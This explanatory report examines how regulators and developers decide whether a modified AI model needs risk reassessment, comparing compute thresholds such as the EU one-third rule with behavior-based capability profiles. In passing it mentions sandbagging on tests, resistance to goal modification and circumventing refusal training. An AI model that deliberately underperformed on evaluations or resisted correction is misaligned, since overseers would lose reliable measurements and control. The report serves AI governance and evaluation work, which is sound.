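# Training inputs or measured behavior: how to judge whether an AI model has changed in ways that matter for risk

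## What counts as a changed AI model, and what turns on the answer

An AI model rarely stays the same after release. Developers retrain chat assistants to write better code, decline fewer harmless questions or run on cheaper hardware, and other companies adapt published models for their own products. After each change, someone must decide whether the result differs enough from its predecessor to need a new study of its dangers, or to count in law as a new model. They can judge by what went into the change (the amount of computation, the data, the stage of training) or by how the changed model behaves in tests, and some rules combine the two. Most updates are minor, but a few are not, and a full study of every one would be slow and expensive, so it matters a good deal which changes a rule treats as significant.

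### How developers build a model

The models behind chat assistants consist of numbers called weights, many billions of them in the largest systems. A fairly short program combines the weights with the user's text to work out the next word or piece of a word, and repeats this step to produce a whole answer. No single weight holds a fact or a skill. An engineer who compares two sets of weights can count how many numbers differ and by how much, but cannot tell from that comparison alone whether the second set gives worse medical advice.

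Training sets a model's weights. A program feeds text to the model, compares the model's predicted next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pre-training is the first large run of this kind. It uses broad data and builds the model's general abilities. After pre-training, the model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen and usually small set of data, such as several thousand questions paired with good answers. Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

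Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act for developers, training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples. Fine-tuning a model on a thousandth as many examples as its original training used therefore takes roughly a thousandth of the compute.

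### How a released model gets altered

The table lists the main methods described in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

| Alteration | What the developer does | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Trains the existing weights on new examples | A new subject, skill or style |
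| Reinforcement learning | Rewards some of the model's own answers over others | More useful answers, or more careful ones |
| Distillation | Trains a "student" model to reproduce the output of a more capable "teacher" | Similar performance at lower running cost |
| Quantization | Stores each weight with less numerical precision | Less memory, faster answers |
| Pruning | Removes weights or groups of weights that seem to matter little | A smaller model |
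| Unlearning | Changes the weights so that particular information is no longer available | Removal of dangerous or private knowledge |

Fine-tuning need not change every weight. In low-rank adaptation, a popular method that needs relatively little computation, the developer leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same effort produces a smaller change when the aim is to add them.

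Some changes leave a model's weights as they were. Moving the model to new chips or a new file format makes no difference to its behavior as long as the outputs stay identical. A better system prompt or a web-search tool can improve an assistant's results a great deal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues treat these as changes to the surrounding system. They classify a chat product's memory of user preferences the same way, because the memory only alters the text that the model receives. They do count a model as modified if its weights keep changing in response to user feedback.

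The boundary between one model and the next is partly a matter of convention. A distilled model may behave like the model it was trained to imitate but share none of its weights. The European Commission conceded that distillation, quantization and the merging of weights make a model hard to delineate, and it deliberately read the word "model" broadly. A model version, a narrower term, is one particular set of trained weights that a developer releases or uses, as distinct from earlier and later sets. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments by which developers can show that they comply with the AI Act, uses the term differently. In its glossary, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, versions of one model may differ in their tools or safeguards as well as in their fine-tuning. "Model" in that text sometimes covers all the versions that together create a risk and sometimes,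 when the task is to compare two models, only a single version.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

One update may change a model's capabilities while another changes its propensities. A capability is something a model can do when made to try, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or planning a long task without help. A propensity is something it tends to do when left to choose. The Code's list of propensities on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, and harmful resistance to having the model's goals modified.

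A developer might take a model that gives detailed answers to questions about breaking into computer networks and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples in which such questions are politely refused. Ordinary users who ask now get a refusal. But the knowledge behind the old answers may still be in the weights, and someone may recover those answers by finding an unusual wording, or by obtaining the weights and training the refusals away. In that case, fine-tuning has changed the model's propensity to answer but not its capability, which is what unlearning aims to remove. The Code lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety measure, and signatories undertake to make such measures robust against both kinds of circumvention. That commitment would make little sense if refusal training reliably erased the underlying ability.

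Conversely, a second round of fine-tuning that removed the refusals would leave every capability score unchanged but make the model more dangerous in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, but they left the measurement of propensities to future work.

Capabilities and propensities require different tests. To measure a capability, evaluators try to get the model's best performance by using careful instructions, tools and repeated attempts. Without that effort, a weak result does not show whether the model was unable to do the task or was able but didn't do it. To measure a propensity, evaluators observe what the model does under conditions close to ordinary use. An evaluation suite designed to measure one may be a poor measure of the other.

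### One update, three decisions

People who ask "Is this a new model?" often conflate three decisions: who is legally responsible for the model, whether anyone must reassess its risks, and whether its release may go ahead. EU rules treat these decisions separately, which makes the rules convenient for following a single case.

Imagine a company whose chat assistant runs on a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Above that amount, the AI Act presumes that a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models and that it therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The company has signed the Code. It is now preparing a routine update, with a few weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks and a little fine-tuning to stop the assistant from refusing harmless medical questions. The update uses about 2 percent of the original training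 compute, and the product will keep its name.

The company was responsible for the model last month and remains so, with the same duties to keep its documentation current and assess risk continuously. The European Commission regards everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after the model reaches the market. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm commentary, says more bluntly that such development is never a new model. Responsibility could have shifted if a hospital software firm had done the fine-tuning on its own account. That firm would be a downstream modifier, which is a party other than the original developer that alters a model. It would become the provider of the modified model only if the change were significant, and the Commission's indicative test for significance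 is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute.

A model may need reassessment even if it still counts as the same model. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, signatories run quick evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and widen them if the results warrant it. They also keep a Model Report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they must update the report and complete a full assessment when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. Those grounds include further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities or propensities.

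Both halves of the imagined update could qualify. Training on programming may also make a model better at attacking software, and a model trained to refuse fewer medical questions may also answer more questions that it should refuse. If early tests suggest either effect, the company has to investigate properly, though the Code lets it keep the parts of the earlier assessment that still hold. New tools, a serious incident or better tests may also require a reassessment, even if the model's weights have not changed.

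Signatories may release an update only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set beforehand. Otherwise they must hold the update back or restrict it, add safeguards, and assess again. When a deliberate change calls for a new report, the company must finish the report and the accompanying assessment before putting the changed model on the market. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, likewise describes the process as one to complete before a significant update as well as before a new model.

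So the company has not made a new model, may well have to reassess the one it has, and cannot yet know whether it may release it. These answers are consistent, but a rule that suits one decision may suit another badly. To divide responsibility, two companies need a criterion that both can check without lengthy argument. Deciding whether to reassess requires a trigger, which is a condition that starts a reassessment without deciding its result. A trigger can be crude if it errs toward reassessing. Deciding whether to release the model requires evidence about the risk itself.

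### Inputs as a stand-in for behavior

An input criterion is based on the compute, data or training stages that went into a change, for example "reassess after any update that uses more than 5 percent of the original compute." An output criterion is based on measured differences in what the model does, for example "reassess if the score on a test of hacking skill rises by more than 5 points." Developers could supply the facts for either. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments keep a register of both the compute used in training, retraining and post-training and the results of developers' own evaluations.

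A criterion based on training inputs, such as compute, is a proxy for a change in behavior that no one has yet measured. Compute matters because training changes a model's weights and therefore its behavior, which may change its risk. A rule based only on compute relies on a prediction about those later effects. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable basis at present.

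A rule that counts FLOP treats two fine-tuning runs of identical size the same, even if one uses commercial contracts and the other uses examples of compliance with dangerous requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues review the quantities a regulator might count for each type of alteration. They find that compute, cost and data do not apply to quantization, and that only its strength does, such as how many bits of precision remain for each weight. A compute rule would therefore record no change, although the stored weights differ from the originals. An input criterion can also cover what the data contained or which training method the developer used, which makes it a better predictor but harder to apply.

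Output criteria also require inference, because a test samples behavior under particular conditions, while people care about behavior in use. The inference is more direct than with input criteria, since testers observe the changed model's behavior, but it can still be wrong.

### The two errors and who pays for them

Any criterion will sometimes trigger a reassessment of a model that has not changed in any way that matters, or miss one that has. Adjusting the threshold to make one of these errors less likely makes the other more likely.

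Suppose that a developer ships 100 updates, 5 of which materially change the risk. A broad rule flags 40 updates, including all 5. A narrow rule flags 4, including 2 of the 5. The broad rule therefore requires 36 more reassessments and finds 3 more of the changes that matter, or 12 extra reassessments for each extra find. It is worth using if, on average, missing one of these changes is worse than doing 12 reassessments. That is plainly true if the change leads the model to help with a biological weapon, and plainly false if it only causes a slip in tone. Pacchiardi and colleagues declined to set thresholds for this sort of reason, calling the choice mostly one of policy. Reducing both missed changes and unnecessary reassessments requires a criterion that tracks risk more closely.

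Needless reassessment takes up the developer's staff time and computing. It also delays the update for users, even though the update may contain a safety fix, and keeps skilled evaluators from models that need their attention more. The burden is heaviest for small firms that adapt other companies' models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines presents the high bar for downstream modifiers as a way to let most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden". Under the Code, signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

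A missed change can harm people other than the developer. Users may rely on advice that has become worse, businesses may build products on documentation that no longer describes the model, and third parties may suffer from what the model helped someone else do. The developer bears only part of this harm, and bears it later, through lawsuits and lost reputation. Because developers usually apply the criterion themselves, they feel the effects of a false alarm immediately but those of a missed change mostly indirectly. This is a reason for caution about thresholds that developers set for themselves. It also lends some support to the precautionary principle in the Code of Practice, which applies to risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data.

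A missed change can also persist in later versions. If the developer uses the altered version as the baseline for the next one, comparing the two will not show the change because the baseline already includes it.

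## The case for judging by training inputs

A company planning an update knows how large it will be long before anyone can test the result, because it has already reserved the chips, assembled the data and chosen the training method. The case for input criteria rests on this early knowledge, which lets a developer apply them before the work begins, at almost no cost, using figures that an outsider could later compare with records.

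Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for deciding which general-purpose models regulators should examine. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training and calculate it before release. Companies that rent out chips could confirm it without disclosing trade secrets. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms.

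Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they wanted it used only as an "initial filter". Compute would determine which developers must notify the authorities and test their models, and the test results would determine which safeguards they need. They considered capability tests a better guide to risk, but thought the tests come too late and take too much work to serve as the filter. Their argument was about which models deserve scrutiny in the first place. Anyone who applies it to updates also has to show that the compute an update adds tracks the change in risk, as total compute roughly tracks the level of risk.

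### Counting the operations

For large language models in which every weight helps to process every piece of text, the European Commission gives this approximation in its guidelines:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. Each weight is used in about two floating-point operations (FLOP) when the model predicts a token, and in about four more when the training program calculates how to adjust that weight. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

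A developer can also start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, the published documentation of an image model lists 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50 percent use, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. An auditor who has the bill for the chips and a description of the model can compute the figure both ways and compare the results. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30 percent.

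So far, outsiders seldom make that comparison. The rules in three jurisdictions surveyed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) all rely on figures that developers report themselves. The EU can go further. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It may also demand information from developers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail. Records therefore make compute checkable in principle, but much depends on whether anyone asks for them.

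Supporters also value legal certainty. Many firms must work out whether they have duties under the AI Act, and the Commission wanted conditions that are simple to check. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of compliance professionals, describes a firm that sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The firm had added its own prompts and a document search, and was unsure whether this made it the provider of a general-purpose model. After taking advice, it decided that it was not, because its changes were limited. Counting training compute would have given the same answer in seconds, since the firm had trained nothing.

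### How much fine-tuning should count

Heim and Koessler would exclude post-training from the compute count. The research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, so they saw no empirical basis for thresholds on pre-training and post-training compute combined. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took around 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 percent in the large models they knew of. Developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, often at different companies, which makes it impractical to measure the compute each time.

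In the same passage, they accept that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Training compute can still serve as a filter for new models, but this concession weakens the case for using it to judge updates. If a step that uses 1 percent of the compute can improve a model as much as a fivefold increase would, the compute used in that step is a poor guide to its effect.

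Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count fine-tuning once it becomes large. They were addressing Executive Order 14110, a US measure since revoked, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but left unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward that total. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then continue training and call it fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to catch this without burdening ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra compute that produces a detectable improvement.

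They took their data from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with scale. Its measure is test loss, a model's average error in predicting text that it has not seen in training. By their reading, loss varies by about 1 percent (one standard deviation) through noise alone, so an observer needs a fall of about 2 percent to be 95 percent sure that a model has really improved. Under the scaling law they used, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The compute ratio that lowers loss to 98 percent of its old value is therefore

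0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent more compute. They rounded this up to 15 percent to avoid false positives.

The derivation is clear, but it relies on average error on general text, which is a coarse measure, and it assumes that the extra compute goes to more training of the same general kind. Specific skills can change with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves plot three families of fine-tuned models, each trained with less than 10 percent additional compute, and note that fine-tuning can have a significant impact on narrow tasks. They also cite UL2R, a training method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. Fifteen percent is a reasonable answer to their question of whether someone has in effect retrained the model, but it doesn't show that smaller updates are safe to ignore.

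### The European one-third rule

Under the AI Act, modifying a general-purpose model can create a new one, but the Act doesn't specify which modifications do so, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines specify that a modifier takes on a provider's duties if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That test concerns the resulting model, and using more than one third of the original training compute is only an "indicative criterion" for having met it.

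For the 70-billion-parameter model, one third of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Dividing by 6 × 70 billion gives 5 trillion tokens. The parameter count is the same before and after modification, so it cancels, and the threshold is crossed when the modifier trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model on a given set of documents takes more compute than training a small one on them, so a fixed limit would have treated the two differently.

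Training the model on 5 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed, or 25 days on 2,000 chips. Given the 30 percent margin of error, a modifier who reports 5 trillion tokens' worth of compute may have used anywhere from 3.5 to 6.5 trillion.

Original developers do not always disclose their compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a third of the 10²³ level above which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. Under this lower figure, a modifier could train the 70-billion-parameter model on only about 79 billion tokens, one sixty-third of what a modifier who knew or could estimate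 the original compute could use.

The Commission gives several reasons for making a modifier responsible when a modification exceeds the threshold. It expects the model's properties to have changed enough to matter to authorities and businesses that build on the model. It also expects the modifier to have used a significant amount of data, which matters for copyright. Where the original model already carried systemic risk, the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

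These are expectations, and the guidelines cite no experiment showing that change becomes significant at one third. As a rough comparison, the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used implies that one third more compute would lower test loss by about 4 percent, twice the smallest change they considered detectable. However, test loss measures average error, so it could fall by a clearly detectable amount without the model changing significantly, and it might not reflect some significant changes at all.

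The duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold depend on the type of model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document its own modification, summarize the new training data and apply a copyright policy to that data. For a systemic-risk model, it must also notify the Commission and take on the full duties of risk assessment, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

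An earlier draft was probably much stricter. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models*, the draft set a fixed limit of roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would have allowed about 7 billion tokens in the example. But Orrick, another law firm, describes the draft limit as a third of the original model's compute, the same as in the final version. Either way, the Commission chose a lenient limit. A spokesperson defended that choice in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* by pointing out that many European businesses only modify existing models.

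The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it describes as primarily forward-looking. At least one product now appears to exceed it. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85 percent of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's original training, Cursor added 5.7 times the original compute, or 17 times the threshold.

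The figure is the company's own, and some of that compute may not count under the Commission's definition, but a tenth of it would be enough. Moonshot has confirmed that Cursor did continued pre-training and "high-compute RL training" for the previous version, Composer 2, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Heim and Koessler's observation that fine-tuning compute is small was sound in 2024 but no longer holds for every model. This partly supports the case for input criteria, since a FLOP count easily identifies a modification like Cursor's.

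The European Commission has promised to review its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) as experience and technology require. In May 2026, its download page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 text. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the publication date as 18 July 2026, which looks like a mistake for 18 July 2025.

### Why the original developer is treated differently

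The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model trains it on another 30 trillion tokens, twice the original amount, the result still counts as the same model. If an unrelated company trains the same weights on 5.1 trillion tokens, it becomes the provider of a modified model, although it changed the model far less.

The rule makes sense as a way to assign responsibility. The original developer already has duties that last for the model's whole life, so declaring the model new would not give duties to anyone who was previously exempt. An outsider has no such duties until some rule creates them. The European Commission also had a practical reason, which was that it is difficult to say where one of a developer's own models ends and the next begins.

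Compute still matters for the original developer, because further training adds to the model's total. The example model has used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on another 8.8 trillion tokens would bring it to 10²⁵, where the Act presumes systemic risk, and the developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission expects developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. Above 10²⁵, a developer could double or triple a model's compute without crossing another threshold, so the decision to reassess depends on other provisions, chiefly in the Code of Practice.

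Treating successive versions as a single model also creates difficulties in some cases. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A heavily retrained version of an old model therefore seems to keep the later deadline, while a new model of similar ability does not get it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own online service, it may be unclear who has modified it. The Commission decides such cases individually, taking into account who controls the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) attributes part of the uncertainty to the guidelines' lack of a clear definition of "model", which leaves it unclear whether the rules cover some modified models at all.

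### Data and training stages

An input criterion can consider the content of the training data as well as the amount of compute. For example, a regulator could require a reassessment whenever a developer trains a model on laboratory methods in virology, or on examples of complying with requests that the model used to refuse. The developer knows what is in its data before training starts and keeps the files afterwards, so a data criterion has much of the appeal of a compute criterion and is more directly tied to risk.

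It is harder to apply, though, because someone has to read and classify the material, which may run to billions of words, and two honest reviewers may disagree about what counts as virology. A list of sensitive subjects also relies on dangerous changes coming from dangerous-looking data, which research on emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after narrow fine-tuning) calls into question. In the European guidelines, data helps to justify the one-third rule and affects what a modifier must document, but no kind of data triggers the rule.

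For original developers, the Commission uses training stage as a criterion, and counts only a new large pre-training run as the start of a new model. Applying this criterion requires no arithmetic, and a developer's plans and logs normally show which kind of run took place.

The weakness is that pre-training and fine-tuning differ only in degree. Pistillo and Villalobos observe that both rely on the same basic operations and differ in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. Cursor described part of its work on Moonshot's model as "continued pretraining", which could fall under either stage. A more robust version of the criterion would be whether the run started from existing weights or random ones, since that is a matter of record. But this would put a vast retraining of an old model in the same category as a brief fine-tuning run, so the size of the change would have to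 be measured some other way.

### Ways around the count

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just under it. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly resistant to this, because a developer who cuts compute usually ends up with a weaker and so less dangerous model. Their argument fails when a developer can keep the counted compute under the threshold without making the model less capable.

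The simplest method is to split the work. A modifier could train the 70-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens in each of six rounds. Each round uses less than 7 percent of the original compute, but together they exceed one third. The European guidelines refer to "the modification" and do not specify whether successive rounds are counted together. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal does count them together, because it covers fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". FLOP are easy to count this way, since a developer can keep a running total. This may soon be the only workable approach, because Cursor releases improved versions of Composer several times a day, and nobody could assess each one as a separate modification.

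A running total works less well when several companies are involved. If two firms in turn each add 20 percent of a published model's original training compute, the final model has been trained with 40 percent more compute than the original, but neither firm has exceeded the threshold. To catch this, each firm would have to pass its figures to the next, and someone would have to decide whether the last firm is responsible for training it did not do.

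Distillation is a more serious problem, because it passes abilities from a teacher model to a student model without repeating the compute that produced them. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, and that a student may be up to ten times smaller than its teacher. They suggest that regulators allow for a reduction of up to tenfold when calculating compute for such models.

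The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, but includes the compute the teacher uses to generate training examples, even ones the developer later discards, unless the resulting data are publicly accessible. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens for a student with 7 billion. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the data takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the student takes only 8.4 × 10²². The sum is about a fifth of the systemic-risk threshold, however capable the teacher was. The Commission can still designate the student as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, which is a good safeguard but relies on outputs rather than training inputs.

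A modifier who claims not to know the original model's training compute generally faces a stricter limit, because the substitute thresholds are about the lowest that the ordinary rule could produce for a model of each class. This creates a difficulty for honest modifiers, who depend on someone else for the figure. Endal and colleagues list this among their practical complaints, along with poor communication from suppliers. A firm that trains on 200 billion tokens is far below the threshold if the original developer has published its compute figures and well above it if not, even though the modified model may behave identically in either case.

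Developers can also improve results by using more compute when the model runs, for example by letting it work on a problem for longer. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount for each answer can typically make up for about 100 times less training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute regimes and finds none that imposes an obligation based on this kind of use. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take it into account. But the amount depends on customers and changes from one question to the next, so a rule that counted it would no longer rest on a stable figure available early, which is what made compute attractive.

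A firm needs none of these tactics if the change that matters takes little compute. Endal and colleagues object that the one-third threshold may miss modifications that use little compute but substantially alter a model's risk, and they report that the AI Office acknowledged this limitation. The Commission formally replies that the threshold is only indicative and that the real test is significant change. A modification below the threshold can therefore still make a firm the provider.

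But that reply weakens the claim to legal certainty. If the real test can override the number, a firm far below one third still has to ask whether its modification was significant. Endal and colleagues describe two ways that firms can respond. A cautious firm documents every adaptation as though it were a provider, while a more pragmatic one assumes it has no duties unless it crosses the compute threshold or clearly alters the model's behavior or risk. The European Commission's FAQ leans toward the second reading, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. But the Commission adds on the same page that each case needs individual assessment. Depending on how the Commission enforces it, the rule may either give firms certainty or cover dangerous changes made with little compute, but it cannot fully do both.

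### California's fixed threshold

California nearly adopted another version of the rule in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost over $10 million. A model fine-tuned with less would have counted only as a "derivative" of the original. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

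Because the threshold was a fixed amount, a modifier did not need to know exactly how much compute the original developer had used. But how strict the threshold was depended on the size of the original model, as comparing it with the relative thresholds shows. The amounts are the fine-tuning compute, in FLOP, at which each rule takes effect.

| Original training compute | European one-third rule | Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent | SB 1047 |
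|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²³ | Original not covered |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁷ | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |

California's limit was about 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, close to the European figure, but only 3 percent for a model ten times larger. The bill would have let a state agency revise that limit from 2027, since a fixed threshold has to be updated if models keep growing. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill as counting fine-tuning only if the original model was already covered. On that reading, a developer could have started with a model just below 10²⁶ and nearly doubled its compute without bringing the result under the bill.

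An earlier draft of the bill would have covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The legislature replaced this standard of expected performance with a count of operations and a cost condition. Newsom questioned that choice in his veto message, writing that the key issue was whether to regulate by cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

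## The case for judging by measured behavior

Supporters of output criteria want roughly what Newsom proposed as an alternative, which is to evaluate a system's actual risks. A model does harm or good through its answers and actions, so a reassessment rule exists to find changes in those, and compute and data only allow a guess at them. A safety evaluator learns nothing useful from the number of chips used for an update if the model behaves just as its predecessor did, and a model that behaves worse is no safer because its update took little compute.

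*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model whose rate of urgent-care recommendations fell from 29.0 to 10.8 percent after fine-tuning. A count of training FLOP could not have revealed this drop, though whether the drop is harmful depends on how many of the original recommendations were right.

Judging by behavior also closes a loophole. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company that deploys a high-risk AI system might steer it with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it has made no substantial modification, even if the effect is the same. A rule based on the system's behavior would treat the two alike, if evaluators test the system with those prompts in place.

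Supporters can also cite the AI Act, which defines a general-purpose model by the generality it displays and the range of tasks it performs competently. If a model counts as general-purpose because of its behavior, it seems natural to check whether that behavior has changed before calling a modified version a new model.

### The study for the Joint Research Centre

Pacchiardi and colleagues have worked out this approach in the most detail. Their study asks when a modified general-purpose model should count as a distinct one. They doubt that the question has an objective answer, and compare it to the old puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after its owners have replaced every plank. They belonged to a pool of 15 outside experts who advised the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the editors stress that the study does not represent the Commission's position.

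Pacchiardi and colleagues first considered borrowing the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under that rule, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, and a test of compliance does not help decide which duties apply. The allowance for planned changes looked more promising, since a provider could declare in advance how much fine-tuning it expected and show that the model would still meet the requirements afterwards. Showing this would require a mathematical bound on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift behavior. The researchers know of no technique that supplies one and doubt that anyone will develop one soon.

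If nobody can predict the change, someone has to measure it. The study suggests measuring it directly by comparing either the two versions' capability profiles, which summarize how difficult a task each version can manage in several broad areas, or their answers to individual test questions. The study would also allow proxies such as compute as a cheaper substitute, but only after experiments have shown that the proxies predict the measured change.

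### How to build a capability profile

The profiles come from a method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed it because ordinary benchmark scores explain little. A score of 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition depends on how hard that year's questions were, so it is little help in predicting whether the model will solve a particular problem or how it would do on another mathematics test.

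Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scoring guides, each covering one ability, one field of knowledge or some other source of difficulty. A language model uses each guide to give every test question a demand level, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Using a language model made it practical to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

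Evaluators then run the model on the questions and measure how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Its level in a domain is the demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model solves 80 percent of the reasoning questions at level 3 and 20 percent of those at level 4, its reasoning level is about 3.5. Evaluators don't count questions that demand more of another ability than of the one being measured, so a model doesn't lose marks for reasoning because the text was hard to read.

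For regulatory use, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, narrowed the scales to four domains:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualization, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They report average levels of 2.30 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3.90 for GPT-4o and 5.33 for o1, all now older models. They also want evaluators to set the test conditions beforehand, including any tools the model may use, and to guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

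### Turning two profiles into one number

To say how far apart two profiles are, evaluators have to combine several differences into a single distance. Write *n* for the number of domains, *C*ₒ,ᵢ for the original model's level in domain *i*, and *C*ₐ,ᵢ for the altered model's level in the same domain. Vertical bars mean the size of a difference, whether it is a gain or a loss. Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two main distances:

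summed distance: d₁ = |*C*ₒ,₁ − *C*ₐ,₁| + |*C*ₒ,₂ − *C*ₐ,₂| + … + |*C*ₒ,ₙ − *C*ₐ,ₙ|

largest single distance: d∞ = the largest of those *n* differences

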